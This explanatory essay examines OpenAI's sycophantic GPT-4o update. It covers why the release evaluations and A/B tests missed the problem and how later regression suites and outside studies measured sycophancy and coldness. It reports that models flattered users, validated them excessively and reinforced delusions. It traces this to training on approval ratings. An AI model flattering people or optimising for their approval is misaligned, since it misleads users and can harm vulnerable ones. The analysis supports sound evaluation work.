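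Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI released the version known internally as HH.

| Method | What it examined | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
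| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert hands-on testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it and came back more often |

None of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had a section against it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

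It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI had a more definite warning than its account suggests.

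### What an A/B test can and can't measure

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how the two groups respond. With enough users, it can detect very small differences. Suppose each version gets 100,000 ratings, of which 80% are positive for the old version and 81% for the new. The standard error of the difference is about 0.18 points, so the one-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

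The test shows reliably that users approve of the new version more, but not why. Suppose

approval = usefulness + effect of flattery + noise,

and an update makes the model 1 point less useful while adding 3 points through flattery. Approval rises by 2 points. Thumbs-up data will reward this change in training, and the A/B test will then confirm that users like the result. The preference for agreeable answers that affects votes on Chatbot Arena therefore influenced both the training and one of the main release checks.

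An A/B test also provides little evidence about what happens after it ends. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Return visits cover a longer period than ratings, but people may return because the model is useful or because they have become dependent on it. Averages can hide rare harms too. If an update harmed one user in 1,000 and all of these users changed their ratings from positive to negative, approval would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Some of them might even rate the harmful conversations highly.

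Users don't always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because instructing a chatbot to flatter may produce clumsy flattery, while training on ratings favours the kind people rate highly. But the experiment suggests that approval stops rising beyond some level of flattery.

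### Which faults another method would have fixed

A test for sycophancy would have filled the gap in what OpenAI measured, and would probably have shown that HH was worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also described as too sycophantic. A series of models can pass a test that only compares each new version with the current one, even if all of them are too sycophantic. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, agrees that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but asks what they would have shown.

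Another measure of user approval, such as a survey of more users or a side-by-side comparison of responses, would not have fixed the correlated errors because it would have captured the same preference. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model against a different standard. After the release, vocal users also objected to the flattery in their own words, which gave OpenAI information that a thumbs-up rate could not.

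Adding another evaluation method does not fix a rule that lets the company disregard the result. Before the release, OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. It could have treated a sycophancy score the same way. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

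### The case for overruling the testers

OpenAI had some reason to discount the warning. The few testers could have only a small number of conversations and had no stated criterion for "off", and people who know a model well may dislike any change in its style. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so even experienced reviewers raise many objections that others don't share. Giving every tester a veto would stop many sound updates, just as extra blockers in FrontierCode cause good patches to be rejected.

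Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 sound updates. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 25% chance of being faulty. Releasing it would be right three times out of four, but the company should still wait if a bad release does more than three times as much harm as an unnecessary delay.

If the suspected fault is flattery, a good A/B result should not necessarily reassure OpenAI, because faulty updates may do better with users than sound ones. Suppose 25% of the updates that worry testers are faulty, and 80% of the faulty updates win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of the sound ones. A win then raises the chance that a worrying update is faulty from 25% to 31%. OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence against the testers' warning, but for this fault it may have been weak evidence that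 the warning was right.

Besides releasing or withholding the update, OpenAI could have turned the testers' impression into a measurement. Reviewers could have compared 200 pairs of responses from the old and new versions, without knowing which was which, and picked the more flattering response in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, reviewers would have picked the new one about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A result of 65% would have been very hard to dismiss. At two minutes per pair, the work would have taken less than seven hours.

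### New rules for release

OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

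These changes address the missing measurement and the decision rule. The alpha phase may help with the correlated errors if volunteers explain what they dislike, but it may help less if OpenAI reduces their feedback to an approval score.

Evaluation methods still give conflicting results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it because online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This was more defensible than the decision on HH, because the online tests measured the harmful behaviour itself, not just user approval. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

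Online tests can easily miss a change in how often something rare happens. If a new version doubled the rate of harmful responses from 1 to 2 per 100,000 conversations, a test with 200,000 conversations per version would find, on average, two from the old version and four from the new one. That difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI did not report how many conversations it had checked.

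The same document mentions a "majority rule" for one set of biological risk evaluations. After two of three tests came out below the danger threshold, OpenAI skipped the third because it could not change the conclusion. A majority rule would not have stopped the release of HH, since three of the four methods gave favourable results. Counting methods equally makes sense only if each could have detected the problem, and in April 2025 most of OpenAI's could not.

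### Turning past failures into permanent tests

A developer can turn a failure like this into a regression test for new versions. It collects conversations in which the old model behaved badly, writes down what a good response would have been, and has people or an automated judge grade each new version on the same prompts. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluation sets for sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's August 2026 evaluations include "User Flagged Failures", a set of conversations in which users had reported factual errors.

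A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a few new failures don't prove that a version is worse. Suppose a suite has 1,000 conversations, and the new version fails 40 that the old one passed but passes 25 that the old one failed. The net loss of 15 has a standard error of about √(40 + 25), or 8, so it is borderline evidence of a decline.

Building a suite from an old model's failures also makes its successor look better than it is. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of conversations, and both fail on 4%. On a suite of only the old version's failures, the old version fails every time and the new one fails 40% of the time, although they are equally good overall. Evaluators can check for this with conversations that they did not select for failure. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on the user-flagged conversations, and the reduction was about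 the same on prompts representative of ordinary fact-heavy conversations. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of that improvement.

A larger weakness is that a suite, like regression tests for software, misses new kinds of failure. After the rollback, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that training for one of these, "Nerdy", accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as all others. The habit also spread to responses without that personality.

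User complaints that the model was overfamiliar, rather than a falling evaluation score, led OpenAI to investigate, and a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked colleagues to include them. The goblins were mostly harmless, and a test for flattery would not have caught them, but like the sycophancy they came from a reward signal that favoured something nobody had intended.

Running a new model on a representative sample of real conversations can reveal changes that tests built from past failures miss. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5, using de-identified user traffic to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. But graders count only the faults they have been told to look for, so someone still has to read some responses without looking for a particular fault.

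A permanent test can also become a training target. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) warns against using its own sycophancy judge this way, because the model would learn to satisfy the judge.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen

OpenAI reported that the sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The agreement between the two measurements suggests that the improvement was not limited to the fixed prompts. This evidence is weaker because the system card does not explain whether training and both measurements used different graders.

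*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) supports this independently. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice) per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, though the main results held with either grader's scores.

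The study also shows how quickly such results can go out of date. In August 2025, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offered to developers for testing its chat model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the version under the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio, so a regression test from August would no longer have described it.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. A test for sycophancy alone can't detect coldness, so Pulipaka and colleagues scored eight models separately for sycophancy and for failing to acknowledge users' feelings. The table shows failure rates in percent for two of the models under three sets of instructions.

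| Model | Instructions | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Put accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Be accurate and warm | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Be accurate and warm | 8.2 | At most 0.9 |

A developer who looked only at sycophancy would choose the instructions that put accuracy first and miss their drawback. The second score helps because it measures a different quality. The results for the balanced instructions are less reliable because the researchers wrote those instructions with their own scoring rules in mind. The rates also don't show how often the models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy.

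Sycophancy has not clearly declined across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. But their test covers only a model's first response, and in FIGS 94% of the sycophantic failures came later in the conversation. A model that had become better at resisting repeated pressure might therefore show no improvement on it.

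OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). That May, a research lead at the company said a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant had improved on sycophancy but gave no figure (Thurrott, *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*). The August 2026 document on GPT-5.6 has no sycophancy score either, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.
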